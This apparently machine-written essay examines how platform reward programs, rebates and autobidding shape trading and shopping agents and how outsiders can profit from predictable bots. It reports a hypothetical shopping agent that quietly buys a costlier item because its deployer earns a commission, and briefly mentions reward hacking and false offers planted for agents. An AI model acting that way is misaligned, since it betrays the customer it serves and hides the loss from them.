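# How Platform Incentive Programs Steer Deployed Agents into Exploitable Behavior

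## Platform incentive programs and how they reach an agent

An incentive program is a published scheme in which a platform or another outside party pays for specified actions, such as placing an order, attracting readers or referring a buyer. Software acting on someone else's behalf now often responds to these offers. The payment can change what the software does, and outsiders who have read the program's terms may be able to predict the change and profit from it.

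Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on sports results, elections and the price of bitcoin, runs one such program. According to Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards*, the company pays traders every day for orders waiting on its market, and pays more for orders closer to the current price. The free bot *polymarket-sports-mm*, which the developer spfunctions built to collect these rewards, keeps a buy order and a sell order one price step either side of the middle of the market. A trader who thought a team was underrated would normally bid more for it, but the bot changes only the size of its orders because moving the price to express a view, in the developer's words, "kills your score". Anyone who knows the rewards program can make a good guess at where the bot's orders will be.

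The bot is the agent, meaning software that chooses actions on someone's behalf, by fixed rules or with a language model. The person or firm that runs the bot is its operator, who bears the gains and losses. Polymarket is the platform, and whoever trades against the bot is the counterparty. Some agents also have a customer other than the operator. For example, a broker's order router handles clients' orders, and a shopping assistant spends its user's money.

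When an agent acts for a customer, the customer can bear the loss while someone else receives the payment. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450 and buys the $450 one because the company that deployed the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn that the lower price existed. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty in agency law. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that researchers studying language-model agents have mostly overlooked such conflicts because they assume a user and a helper with a shared goal, while companies already sell agents that negotiate phone bills or make sales calls for someone else.

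### Orders, prices and the cost of standing close

A Polymarket contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 50 cents corresponds roughly to even odds. A trader can submit a limit order, which sets a price and waits in the order book (the list of waiting offers) until somebody accepts it or its owner cancels it. A market order trades at once, at the best price on the book. The trader whose order was waiting is the maker, and the one who trades against it is the taker. The gap between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell is the spread, and the point halfway between them is the midpoint. Platforms want waiting orders because these supply liquidity, which *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach) defines as the ability to trade without causing a large price change.

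Suppose the best offer to buy is 45 cents and the best offer to sell is 55. The spread is 10 cents and the midpoint is 50. A bot now offers to buy 100 contracts at 49 and to sell 100 at 51. If one trader sells it 100 contracts and another buys 100 from it, the operator earns 2 cents a contract, or $2. Then the team scores, and the contract is worth 60 cents. A trader who saw the goal before the bot updated its orders buys 100 contracts at 51. The operator has sold contracts worth $60 for $51, and the $9 loss cancels the profit from more than four of the earlier $2 rounds.

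This is adverse selection, the maker's loss from trading mostly with people who know more about where the price is going. (*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses the phrase in economists' broader sense, for any bargain in which one side hides what it knows beforehand.) If the bot had been selling at 55, the same trade would have cost it $5. Quoting farther from the midpoint protects a maker, but Polymarket's reward pays makers to quote closer to it.

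Trading records suggest that successful makers value the protection. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) examined 738,393 trades in Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts over about a day. Persistent makers earned 91.4% of their profit when contracts settled and the rest from buying and selling before then. The paper infers that a maker who keeps earning there must be quoting outside the range into which news will move the price. This finding covers one day in one fast-moving product, so it may not apply to an election market that runs for months. In sports, though, the reward encourages makers to keep orders on the book during play, when news arrives fastest. In April 2026, spfunctions listed a reward pool of $7,700 for each NBA game, of which $5,550 was for orders during play. As a safeguard, the bot cancels all its orders and waits ten seconds if the midpoint jumps, but during play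 it checks the book only once a second, so a faster taker can still get the old price.

### What the programs pay for

The oldest arrangement pays for completed trades. Under maker-taker pricing, an exchange charges takers a fee and gives part of it to makers as a liquidity rebate. Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program* worked this way across most of its markets until November 20, 2026. A taker who bought 100 sports contracts at 50 cents paid a fee of $1.25, and 15% of it, about 19 cents, went to makers. Since then, according to Polymarket's *Maker Rebates*, the percentage has depended on how much a maker traded over the previous 30 days. The platform can change such terms at any time. When Polymarket launched rebates for its 15-minute crypto markets in January 2026, makers received all of the taker fees from Friday to Sunday but only 20% from Monday, so an operator who had tuned a bot to the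 weekend rate had the wrong rate by Monday.

Polymarket also pays takers for volume, through one-time bonuses that range from $10 to $25,000 as their trading total reaches higher tiers. Paying for volume tempts traders to wash trade, which means trading with themselves or with accounts they control to increase the total.

Programs that reward resting orders, like the one in the opening example, do not require a trade. Under the *Liquidity Rewards Program* at the crypto exchange Gemini, "resting orders score whether or not they fill". Polymarket takes a snapshot of the book at a random moment in each minute, scores the waiting orders by a formula that favors closeness to the midpoint, size and offers on both sides, and divides a fixed daily pool in proportion to the scores. A maker has to take on the risk of a trade to earn a rebate, but one earning resting-order rewards may prefer that its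 orders never fill. Because the pool is fixed, each bot that moves closer to the midpoint reduces the others' income, which gives them a reason to move closer too.

Social networks pay for engagement. Under X's *Original Content Rewards Program*, which replaced its revenue sharing in September 2026, creators earn money when paying subscribers see their posts in the main feed. The rules exclude content "created or posted using automated means", so an agent that earns money through the program is breaking them.

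Referral payments reward whoever sends a buyer or a reader. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes splitting a publisher's advertising revenue with the company whose AI assistant shows the advertisement, to give that company a reason to carry it. It concedes that users would probably prefer an assistant without advertisements.

Agents also call outside tools, some of which charge by the call. The x402 protocol lets software pay for each resource it uses in stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to a currency. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) points out that an intermediary covers the transaction fees, so a seller can pay itself millions of times at almost no cost, and those payments look the same as real sales in the public record. Any reward tied to the number of paid calls would be vulnerable to these self-payments.

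Finally, some programs base payments on reported revenue. According to SalesTechStar's *Virtuals Protocol Launches First Revenue Network to Expand Agent-to-Agent AI Commerce*, a reposted press release from February 2026, the crypto project Virtuals Protocol planned to distribute up to $1 million a month to agents that sell services through its system. Someone who controls both the buyer and the seller can fake revenue by paying themselves, losing only the platform's fees.

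### Three routes to the agent

An incentive program reaches an agent most simply through the operator, who reads the program's terms and changes the agent's settings. In spfunctions's bot, the distance from the midpoint is a line in a configuration file, next to a $5,000 cap on total exposure and a $500 daily loss limit. The bot that itgoyo distributes in *Poly-Maker* reads its trading parameters from a Google spreadsheet. Such bots need no representation of the reward, because a person has already done the reasoning and the bot carries out the result.

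Incentive programs can also reach an agent through training, which is less visible. A trading firm will naturally train a learning system to raise its income. If the income figure includes rewards, the system will drift toward whatever earns them, even if nobody at the firm decided that it should. Including them takes little work, because Polymarket reports each account's daily reward earnings in a form that software can read. The behavior may also continue after the rewards end. Polymarket put up $1 million in August for makers in certain short-term crypto markets and has since closed that allocation, but a system trained on August's income would keep behaving the same way until somebody retrained it.

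An agent can also read the offer while it works. Any program can request a list of Polymarket's markets, sorted by daily reward, without logging in. A language-model agent with a loose instruction to make money on sports contracts could find that list and choose markets by weighing the rewards against the risks. A rule-based bot can sort the same list only if a programmer has programmed it to.

Each route requires different evidence. Configuration files and company records can reveal an operator's choice. For a trained system, researchers have to compare versions trained with and without the reward. For an agent that reads offers, it may be enough to run the same task once with the offer and once without it.

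### From payment to exploitation

The claim that incentive programs steer agents into exploitable behavior has three parts: the payment changes what the agent does, the change harms the operator or customer, and another party profits from the change. People often mistake evidence of one part for evidence of all three.

Suppose the operator of the bot that quotes 49 and 51 would have quoted 45 and 55 without the reward. The payment has then steered the agent, because it changed the agent's behavior. Each trade with a better-informed taker now costs the operator $9 instead of $5. If the reward is $10 a day and we ignore ordinary trades, the operator comes out $2 ahead on a day with two informed trades, which cost an extra $8, and $2 behind on a day with three, which cost an extra $12. On both days, the fast taker collects the extra $4 per trade because of the program. But on the two-trade day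 the operator is still better off, and the taker's extra gain in effect comes out of Polymarket's budget. Exploitation, as used here, requires the other party to profit at the expense of the operator or the customer, so only the three-trade day qualifies.

In a real case, it is harder to tell whether a reward caused a bot's losses, because nobody observes the quotes the bot would have posted without the reward. Fast traders were profiting from slow market makers long before these programs existed, so losses alone do not establish the cause.

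In Riedl and Desai's shopping example, the agent does what its operator wants and the operator gains, while the customer overpays by $25. Brokers who keep exchange rebates earned on their clients' orders raise the same worry. In farming, the platform loses because someone collects the reward without supplying what the reward was meant to buy. Farming and exploitation can both occur on the same market. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (2026) traced $13,397.65 in liquidity rewards to 1,567 addresses that it links to attacks on trade settlement, and it also describes an attacker who posted fake bargains to lure trading bots.

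The influence of incentive programs on agents differs somewhat from reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developer intended. Reward hacking exploits a flaw in how the developer's reward measures success, whereas in an incentive program an outsider pays real money, and the agent may be working exactly as its operator wishes. Incentive programs also differ from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message so that an agent will obey them, because the programs are usually public and their offers genuine. The categories can overlap, for instance when a trained agent learns to farm a program, or when a seller writes a false offer for agents to read.

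### Two paymasters, and work that is hard to measure

Economists studied this structure long before software agents took part in it. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) modeled several principals (the parties who want something done) independently offering rewards to the same agent. Their examples include brokers and commission merchants in wholesale trade. In the model, the agent responds only to the sum of the offers, so each principal can cancel out what the others have promised and add its own terms. Their separate offers generally lead to a worse action than they would have chosen together, unless full cooperation could have achieved the ideal result at the ideal cost. More recently, *Decomposing Common Agency* (2026) studies an agent with private information who faces a separate menu of options from each principal.

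An operator who knows about a platform's reward can cancel its effect in practice, for example by subtracting rewards from the income figure used to train a bot, but a customer who doesn't know about the payment can't. Bernheim and Whinston excluded bribes from their model because, they reasoned, someone paying a bribe has no established power to set terms and must bargain with the agent. An undisclosed commission to a shopping assistant looks more like a bribe than a published rebate. When there is a customer, the operator often takes both the customer's fees and the platform's payments, then configures the software accordingly.

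Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied agents who have several duties, only some of which are easy to measure. Performance pay then both encourages effort and shifts it toward the duties that earn the pay. Teachers rewarded for test scores may neglect curiosity and writing, and factory workers paid by the piece may make more pieces of lower quality or wear out the machines. The harder it is to measure the neglected duty, the weaker the case for rewarding the measurable one, and a flat wage can be the best contract.

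Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also covers outside work. An employer should restrict it most when the inside work is hard to measure, so a salesperson on commission can have more freedom than an official on a fixed salary. For software agents, this suggests that a third party's payment is less dangerous to a trading firm, which sees its profit and loss every evening, than to a shopper who cannot tell whether a recommendation was the best one. The model fits software imperfectly because its agent has limited attention and finds effort burdensome, while a program does not get tired. But a trading bot has limited capital and a shopping agent buys one item out of many, so a payment for one choice still draws the agent away from the others.

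## Models of how rebates change a trading agent's choices

An exchange that pays makers usually funds the rebate by charging takers, and traders can offset that transfer by changing their prices. If they offset all of it, the rebate changes quoted prices but not what anyone pays or receives after fees and rebates. Colliard and Foucault (2011), in *Trading Fees and Efficiency in Limit Order Markets*, proved that this happens under certain conditions. Their result is the best argument that rebates are harmless, and most later models can be read as exceptions to it.

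### When only the total fee counts

Suppose one stock exchange charges takers 0.01 cents a share and neither charges nor pays makers. If a maker there offers to sell at $10.0100, the buyer pays $10.0101 including the fee, and the seller receives $10.0100. A second exchange charges takers 0.30 cents and pays makers 0.29 cents, so it also keeps 0.01 cents. If makers on the second exchange cut their price by the amount of the rebate, to $10.0071, the buyer still pays $10.0101 and the seller still receives $10.0100. Makers who want to buy likewise raise their bids by 0.29 cents. If the first exchange shows a spread of 2 cents, the second shows 1.42 cents, but prices after fees and rebates are the same on both.

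Makers cut their prices because takers would otherwise turn them down. In Colliard and Foucault's model, buyers and sellers arrive one at a time. Each can accept a waiting offer, post an offer for the next arrival, or trade with a dealer. Write H for what the share is worth to a buyer, L for what it is worth to a seller, and V for what the buyer could gain by refusing the offer and doing something else. The buyer will pay at most H − V − (take fee). A seller who is aiming at this buyer posts exactly that price, pays the make fee (a negative number if it is a rebate) and gives up a share worth L. The seller's gain is therefore

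H − L − V − (take fee + make fee).

The two fees appear only as a sum, and V depends on them only through that sum. If an exchange raises the taker fee and lowers the maker fee by the same amount, nobody's gain changes, so nobody has a reason to switch between posting offers and accepting them.

This contradicts the usual case for rebates, which is that they attract waiting orders and that waiting orders attract takers. In *Pricing Liquidity in Electronic Markets*, a review for the UK government, Foucault explains that a larger rebate at first tempts traders to post offers instead of accepting them. But with more offers waiting and fewer takers, each offer is less likely to fill, so makers improve their prices until the advantage is gone. In Foucault's numerical example, competition forces makers to leave takers 40% of the gain from each trade, and the exchange keeps 0.07 cents. By his formula,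 the quoted spread is 19.916 cents if takers pay the whole fee, 19.456 cents if takers pay 0.30 cents and makers receive 0.23, and 20.516 cents if makers pay 0.30 cents and takers receive 0.23. After fees, the spread is 20.056 cents in all three cases.

In Foucault's example, a higher total fee widens the spread after fees, and in Colliard and Foucault's model, it can make waiting offers either more or less likely to fill. So a study that finds an effect when an exchange changes both the total fee and its split does not refute the neutrality result.

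When the fee split is neutral, a rebate can change a market-making bot's quotes without harming the bot. The bot on the second exchange quotes 0.29 cents closer on each side than it would on the first, but a better-informed taker who hits its offer still pays the same net price, so the bot is no more exposed than before. *Maker-Taker Fees and Informed Trading in a Low-Latency Limit Order Market* (Brolley and Malinova, 2012) models investors who have private information about the share's value, and shows that the split is still neutral as long as all traders pay their own fees.

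But agents do have to account for the fees. Suppose the exchange with the 0.30-cent take fee displays an offer of $10.0071, and the exchange with the 0.01-cent fee displays one of $10.0090. An order router that looks only at displayed prices picks the first and pays $10.0101, when it could have paid $10.0091. Foucault points out that US rules encouraged this mistake by requiring exchanges to pass orders on to the best displayed price, before fees. Regulators capped take fees at 0.30 cents a share in 2006 because an exchange could otherwise have attracted orders with a good displayed price and a very high take fee.

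### Prices that move in steps

Makers can offset a 0.29-cent rebate only if they can move their prices by 0.29 cents, which they can't do where prices move in whole cents. Foucault, Kadan and Kandel (2009) studied this case in *Liquidity Cycles and Make/Take Fees in Electronic Markets*.

In their model, takers value a share more highly than makers do, and the price steps leave only one price at which both sides gain. Suppose the difference in value is 1 cent and this price is half a cent above the maker's valuation. With a take fee of 0.01 cents and no rebate, the maker gains 0.50 cents on each trade and the taker gains 0.49. With a take fee of 0.30 cents and a rebate of 0.29, the maker gains 0.79 cents and the taker gains 0.20. Because the price doesn't change, the rebate makes each trade worth 58% more to the maker.

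This incentive leads makers to watch the market more closely. After each trade, the first maker to post a new offer gets the next trade, and the first taker to notice a good offer gets to accept it. Watching costs money, or at least uses computing capacity that could have gone to another market. A rebate makes watching worth more to makers and less to takers. Each side's attention also encourages the other's, since takers have more reason to watch a market where good offers appear quickly, and makers have more reason to watch one where takers accept them quickly. An exchange whose makers are slow can therefore increase trading by paying them, and Foucault argues that traders as a group may end up better off.

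So even where the split matters, its effect can be good. The model leaves out informed traders, though, so the price never moves against a maker who reacts faster to a rebate. The same limit on prices could have affected Polymarket's older rebate, which came to 19 cents on 100 sports contracts, or 0.19 cents each. Makers could not have passed on so small an amount in a market that quoted in whole cents.

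### Brokers who keep the rebate

Neutrality also fails when the person who owns the order does not receive the rebate. Angel, Harris and Spatt, whom Foucault quotes, accept that net prices should not depend on the split in a competitive market, but warn that a broker who routes orders to collect rebates may not be serving its customers. *Can Brokers Have It All?* (Battalio, Corwin and Jennings, 2016) identified retail brokers that seem to route orders this way.

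Keeping rebates from investors does not have to hurt them. In the second version of Brolley and Malinova's model, investors pay a broker a flat fee equal to the average exchange fee, while professional market makers collect rebates directly. When the exchange raises the rebate and the take fee together, the professionals narrow the spread. Investors earn no rebate on their waiting orders, so more of them accept the professionals' offers and some stop trading. In the numerical solutions, the flat fee rises but the spread falls by more, and the total gains from trade increase. Brolley and Malinova set aside the possibility that brokers choose exchanges for their own benefit.

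Cimon (2016), in *Broker Routing Decisions in Limit Order Markets*, a Bank of Canada working paper, takes up that possibility. The model has two exchanges with the same total fee, which Cimon sets to zero. To put numbers on it, let a rebate exchange pay makers 0.29 cents and charge takers 0.29 cents, and let an inverse exchange do the opposite. A customer gives the broker a limit order and pays a flat commission if it fills. The broker chooses the exchange and pays or receives the exchange's fee, so its expected profit is

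(chance of a fill) × (commission − make fee).

The chance of a fill depends on where takers go. Brokers send ordinary market orders to the inverse exchange first, because it pays them to take. The rebate exchange gets part of such an order only when the order is too big for the inverse exchange. Informed traders, who appear when the share's value has jumped, hit outdated offers on both. If the chance of a jump is 20%, the customer's order has a 50% chance of filling on the inverse exchange and a 30% chance on the rebate exchange. Informed traders account for a fifth of the fills on the inverse exchange and a third of those on the rebate exchange.

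With a commission of 1 cent a share, the broker expects 0.3 × 1.29 = 0.387 cents from the rebate exchange and 0.5 × 0.71 = 0.355 cents from the inverse exchange. It sends the order to the rebate exchange, where the customer is worse off. With a commission of 2 cents, the figures are 0.687 and 0.855, and the broker chooses the exchange the customer would have chosen. A low commission is therefore a warning sign in this model, although Cimon adds that brokers who maximize their income from exchange fees can afford to charge lower commissions, which return some of the money to customers.

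News makes the conflict worse. If the chance of a jump rises to 60%, an order on the rebate exchange fills 40% of the time, because informed traders trade against it more often. The 2-cent broker now expects to earn 0.916 cents there, compared with 0.855 cents on the inverse exchange, so it switches to the rebate exchange. Three quarters of the customer's fills then come from informed traders. Cimon writes that brokers' routing increases the customers' risk "during periods when adverse selection is highest".

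In the basic model, informed traders don't profit from the broker's choice, because market makers fill every empty place on both exchanges. An informed trader therefore finds the same number of outdated offers wherever the customer's order is. The customer loses trades with uninformed traders. When the chance of a jump is 20%, uninformed traders would fill the order 40% of the time on the inverse exchange but only 20% of the time on the rebate exchange. The broker gains by collecting the rebate, and a market maker gains by taking the customer's place on the inverse exchange.

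An obvious remedy is pass-through, in which the broker passes the exchange's fee or rebate on to the customer. Cimon finds that this only works fully if customers also choose the exchange. A broker who passes on fees but still earns a commission on each fill sends every limit order to the inverse exchange, because orders fill most often there. This hurts customers who would have accepted fewer fills in return for the rebate.

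The basic model predicts more trading on inverse exchanges, but most trading actually takes place on exchanges that pay makers. Cimon corrects this in an extended version where market makers decide whether to post at the best price. Rebates then lead them to quote more aggressively on the rebate exchange, which can increase trading volume there.

### Rewards that depend on the quote

A maker earns the same rebate on a completed trade whatever price it quotes, so it can offset the rebate by changing the price. When the reward is for quoting close to the midpoint, moving the quote also changes the reward.

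Polymarket scores each waiting order with the formula

S = ((v − s)/v)² · b,

where v is the maximum qualifying distance from the midpoint, s is the order's own distance and b is a multiplier. It then multiplies the score by the size of the order. With v = 3 cents and b = 1, an order at 1 cent scores (2/3)² = 4/9 and an order at 2 cents scores (1/3)² = 1/9. The closer order scores four times as much, so a maker would have to post 400 contracts at 2 cents to match 100 at 1 cent. The platform can adjust this pull by changing v. At v = 5 cents the two orders would score 0.64 and 0.36, and the closer one would be worth less than twice as much.

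Polymarket adds up each maker's scores separately for the two sides of the market. An offer to buy the contract that pays if a team wins counts on the same side as an offer to sell the contract that pays if it doesn't, because they amount to the same bet. In the company's worked example, one side totals 111 points and the other 175. The maker's score is normally the smaller number, so the extra 64 points earn nothing. Makers with orders on only one side get a reduced score if the midpoint is between 10 and 90 cents, and no score outside that range. A maker who suspects that the price is about to rise would ordinarily protect itself by withdrawing its offers to sell and leaving its bids in place, but doing so cuts its reward.

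To divide the pool, the last step, Polymarket takes each minute's sample and divides a maker's score by the total for all makers. It adds up these shares over the 1,440 minutes of the day and pays out the pool in proportion. Polymarket adapted its original rules from a program at the crypto exchange dYdX. Under those rules, according to *An In-Depth Overview of Polymarket's Market Making Rewards Program* (2023), it added up a maker's raw scores over a week and multiplied the sum by the fraction of samples in which the maker had scored. Under the current rules, every minute with qualifying orders carries the same weight, however few makers are present. If all the makers but one cancel their orders when news breaks, the one that stays collects that minute's entire share.

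Whether staying in the market is worth the risk depends on the size of the pool. A $40 daily pool comes to 2.8 cents a minute, so a bot loses almost nothing by leaving for ten minutes. The $5,550 that spfunctions listed for orders during an NBA game comes to about $37 a minute if the game lasts two and a half hours. A bot that earns a tenth of that, or about $3.70 a minute, has a reason to stay.

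Cohen, Drake and colleagues (2026), in *Liquidity Provision and Rebate Design in Option Markets*, study such rewards from the exchange's side. In their model, a market maker trades options and chooses whether to match the best price on the book or improve it by one step. Improving the price brings more trades but less profit on each. The exchange pays the maker for as long as its orders wait on the book, and never pays less for the better price. The maker maximizes trading profit plus rewards, minus a penalty for risky holdings. Because the exchange can see every quote and calculate the maker's best response, it can set payments that produce the spreads it wants.

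An outsider who knew the payments and the maker's objective could do a similar calculation. But Cohen and colleagues' model cannot be used to estimate what the outsider would gain, because trades in it arrive at rates that depend on the maker's quote and the spread, not on where the price is heading. In the model, a maker who moves its quote closer takes on more inventory risk but does not attract better-informed traders.

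### A bot that moves closer

A hypothetical bot that can quote either 1 cent or 2 cents from the midpoint shows what adverse selection adds. It trades 1,000 contracts a day at 1 cent and 400 at 2 cents. At first, the price moves against it by an average of 1.5 cents a contract after each trade, so on average it loses half a cent per contract at 1 cent and earns half a cent at 2 cents.

Now Polymarket offers a $40 daily pool with v = 3 cents. The bot has one rival, whose score always equals what the bot would score at 1 cent. If the bot quotes at 1 cent, it gets half the pool. If it quotes at 2 cents, its score is a quarter of the rival's, so it gets a fifth of the pool.

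| Result per day | Quoting at 1 cent | Quoting at 2 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Trading, when adverse selection costs 1.5 cents | −$5 | +$2 |
| Reward | +$20 | +$8 |
| Total | +$15 | +$10 |
| Trading, when adverse selection costs 4 cents | −$30 | −$8 |
| Total with the same reward | −$10 | $0 |

The reward leads the bot to move in from 2 cents to 1 cent, where it makes $5 a day more. Then better-informed traders arrive, and the cost of adverse selection rises to 4 cents. The bot now loses $10 a day, although it could break even by moving back.

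The danger is that the reward hides a trading loss. The operator sees a profit of $15 a day, which is the $20 reward minus $5 lost on trades. Without the reward, the bot should prefer 2 cents once adverse selection costs more than a third of a cent. The reward raises that threshold to about 2.3 cents. When adverse selection costs between 2.3 and 3 cents, the bot still makes money where it is but would make more at 2 cents. If the cost is 2.5 cents, for instance, the bot loses $15 a day on its trades, collects $20 and reports a $5 profit. The operator can't tell from that total that the bot would earn $6 at 2 cents.

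With a rebate of 1.5 cents, the takers gain $5 a day from the platform's pool. With a rebate of 4 cents, they gain $30 a day, $10 of it from the operator. Only the second case counts as exploitation, because part of the gain comes from the operator.

All of this assumes the bot is slow to update. An operator who measured the cost of adverse selection every evening would move the quotes back, or stop quoting, after one bad day. The example also assumes that the cost per contract is the same at both distances, which is unlikely to be exactly true, and that the rival doesn't move its quotes.

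If the rival can move too, the reward produces a prisoner's dilemma. Assuming again a cost of 1.5 cents, and that each bot's trading depends only on its own distance, two bots that quote at 2 cents split the pool and make $22 each. If one moves in to 1 cent, it takes four fifths of the pool and makes $27, leaving the other with $10. So both move in, and each makes $15. The platform gets the narrow spread it was paying for, but each bot makes $7 less than if both had stayed at 2 cents and has less protection against informed traders.

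### Slow quotes

Like the trader who saw the team score before the bot updated its orders, the informed traders in this example only need to be faster than the bot. Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, calculate how far from the current price a maker has to quote in order to break even against such traders. Let θ be the fraction of potential orders that come from them, s the maker's distance from the current price, and Z the movement in the price while the quote stays fixed. Each uninformed order earns the maker s. Informed traders accept the quote only if the price has moved by more than s, and the maker loses the excess. The maker breaks even when

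(1 − θ) · s = θ · (average excess of |Z| over s),

where the excess counts as zero if the price has moved by less than s.

Suppose the price jumps by 4 cents half the time and otherwise stays still. If a fifth of potential orders are informed, the maker has to quote 0.44 cents away. If half are informed, it has to quote 1.33 cents away, because it loses more often and has fewer ordinary trades to pay for the losses.

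A maker can protect itself from informed traders by quoting further from the midpoint, updating its quotes sooner, or screening those traders out. A bot on an open order book can't choose who accepts its offers, so it has only the first two options. Polymarket's reward pays it to quote closer to the midpoint, which makes it rely more on speed, so slow bots should be the most careful about chasing the reward.

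If price changes followed a bell curve, the break-even distance would grow with the square root of the time that the quote stays fixed. *Optimal Adaptive Market Making* (2026), by Zeng and Liu of the company tsaftech, uses this rule in its formula for the cost of slow cancellation. According to the formula, a bot that takes a second to cancel an order loses ten times as much per trade to outdated quotes as one that takes a hundredth of a second.

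Data from crypto markets suggest that the square-root rule understates how much makers lose by being slow. Adadurov and colleagues compared prices on the exchange Binance from June to August 2026 with those in four automated pools that trade ether for a dollar-pegged token. The pools can be stuck with an old price for about 12 seconds. The Binance price did not change in 73% of seconds and moved in jumps. Cutting the exposure from 12 seconds to 1 would remove 84.5% of the expected price movement, whereas the square-root rule implies 71.1%. Traders who bought from the pools while the price was rising, or sold while it was falling, also paid an effective spread 0.111 percentage points lower than those who traded against the trend. This is what one would expect if they were taking advantage of old prices.

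A drawback of faster updating is that it can attract more traders of this kind. Adadurov and colleagues cite their earlier simulations, in which one-second trading intervals increased the number of arbitrage trades between centralized and decentralized exchanges by 535%. Their break-even calculation omits this effect because it holds the mix of traders fixed.

Predictable trends are easier to handle than jumps. Adadurov and colleagues show that a maker who expects the price to drift upward can center its two quotes on the expected price instead of the current one, and doesn't need to set them farther apart. Polymarket's reward formula discourages this shift. A bot with quotes 1 cent either side of the midpoint scores 0.44 per contract on each. If it moves both quotes up by half a cent and the midpoint stays where it is, the bid scores 0.69 and the offer to sell scores 0.25. Since the lower-scoring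 side normally sets the reward, the bot loses more than 40% of its score by acting on its forecast.

A bot can keep its quotes up to date and still rely on outdated estimates. According to *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026), the classic formulas for setting quotes are optimal for "the assumed dynamics, not the observed ones". If an operator calibrated the invented bot when adverse selection cost 1.5 cents, it would keep quoting at 1 cent however good its mathematics was. Bots that learn from their trades should do better, and informed traders are not purely a cost to them. *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) studies learning market makers that face a trade-off between adverse selection and price discovery, the process by which trading brings prices into line with what people know. But a learning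 bot needs losing trades to learn from. If the invented bot takes a week to distinguish the new 4-cent cost from bad luck, it loses $70 before it adjusts.

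## Automated ad bidding: models and records of payments to buyers

A market-making bot that learns from its trades falls behind when conditions change, and in an advertising auction the seller can change conditions on purpose. Economists have modeled in detail what a seller gains by doing this when it knows the bidding software's rule. Nobody outside the auction pays the bidder in these models, so they address whether another party can profit from an agent's predictable behavior, but not whether an outside reward would change that behavior. Evidence about outside rewards comes from records of how media sellers and Google have treated the agencies that run advertisers' campaigns.

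### Auctions, reserves and spending targets

Ad platforms typically auction each impression, meaning one showing of an ad to one person. If the two highest bids are $10 and $6, the winner pays its own bid of $10 in a first-price auction and the runner-up's bid of $6 in a second-price auction. The seller can also set a reserve price, the lowest price it will accept. A reserve of $8 would raise the second-price winner's payment from $6 to $8.

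In a second-price auction, a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what it pays. A bidder who cares only about the profit on that one impression should therefore bid exactly what the impression is worth, and economists call such an auction truthful. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so a bidder has to guess how far below the impression's value it can bid and still win. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey written at Google, reports that the company moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019.

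Many advertisers now leave the bids to an autobidder, software that bids to meet a goal they have stated. The goal may be as many clicks as a daily budget will buy, as many sales as possible at an average cost of no more than $20, or as much sales value as possible at a given return on spending. For the last of these, the autobidder picks impressions to maximize the total value it wins, subject to

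total value won ≥ τ × total spending,

where τ is the target return. In second-price auctions it can do this with a simple rule, which is to multiply its estimate of each impression's value by one common number and bid the result. It raises the number when it has return to spare and lowers the number when the return falls short.

The platform that sells the ads often also supplies and runs the software that bids on them. Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, describe markets where the platform provides the autobidders, predicts the values they use and sets the auction rules.

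A target on the average return allows the autobidder to overpay for one impression when another is cheap. Suppose an advertiser values two impressions at $10 each and asks for at least $1 of value per dollar spent. A rival bids $4 for the first and $14 for the second. The autobidder buys both for $18 and gets $20 of value, which meets the target. An advertiser bidding by hand for profit would have bought only the first and kept $6. The autobidder leaves the advertiser with $2, because it paid $4 more for the second impression than the advertiser thought it was worth.

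A seller who knows this rule can also take the last $2 by setting a reserve of $6 on the first impression. The pair then costs $20, which still meets the target, so the autobidder buys both. A reserve above $6 breaks the target, and the autobidder has to give up the $14 impression.

The seller does not need to know the advertiser's target to find that limit. In *Learning to Price against a Budget and ROI Constrained Buyer*, Golrezaei, Jaillet and colleagues (2021) studied a seller who posts a price for each impression to a single buyer with a private budget and return target. They proved that as the price increases, revenue first rises, then stays flat once the budget limits the buyer's spending, then falls once the return target does. Because this curve has one peak, the seller can search it easily by holding a price for a while, checking the revenue, and moving up or down by halves.

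The table shows the peak for 100 impressions, 50 worth $10 each and 50 worth $4 each. The autobidder has no budget limit and must get at least $1 of value for each dollar it spends.

| Price | Autobidder buys | Seller's revenue | Profit-seeking buyer buys | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 100 | $400 | 100 | $400 |
| $7 | 100 | $700 | 50 | $350 |
| $8 | 75 | $600 | 50 | $400 |
| $10 | 50 | $500 | 50 | $500 |

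At a price of $7, the autobidder also buys the $4 impressions, because its surplus on the $10 impressions covers the loss. The seller earns $700, compared with at most $500 from a profit-seeking buyer. At $8, the autobidder can afford only half of the $4 impressions.

*Robust Auction Design in the Auto-bidding World*, a 2021 paper, reports that well-chosen reserves can improve both revenue and welfare if they do not exceed the bidders' values for the impressions. In the two-auction example, suppose the rival bids its true values. With a $10 reserve on the first impression, the autobidder has no surplus left to raise its bid on the second. The second impression then goes to the rival, who values it at $14, compared with the advertiser's $10. Total value rises from $20 to $24, and the seller collects at least $20, up from $18, but the advertiser still loses its $2 surplus.

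### When a target protects the advertiser

Much of the damage in the two-auction example comes from the advertiser's own instruction to the autobidder to accept anything down to break-even. If the advertiser had demanded $2 of value per dollar spent, the autobidder would have bought only the $4 impression, and the advertiser would have kept the full $6.

Mehta and Perlroth (2023), who both work at Google, argue in *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* that setting a target for average cost can protect a profit-seeking advertiser better than an ordinary bid. In their model, the seller announces a reserve price, the advertiser chooses either a bid or a target, and the seller may then change the reserve.

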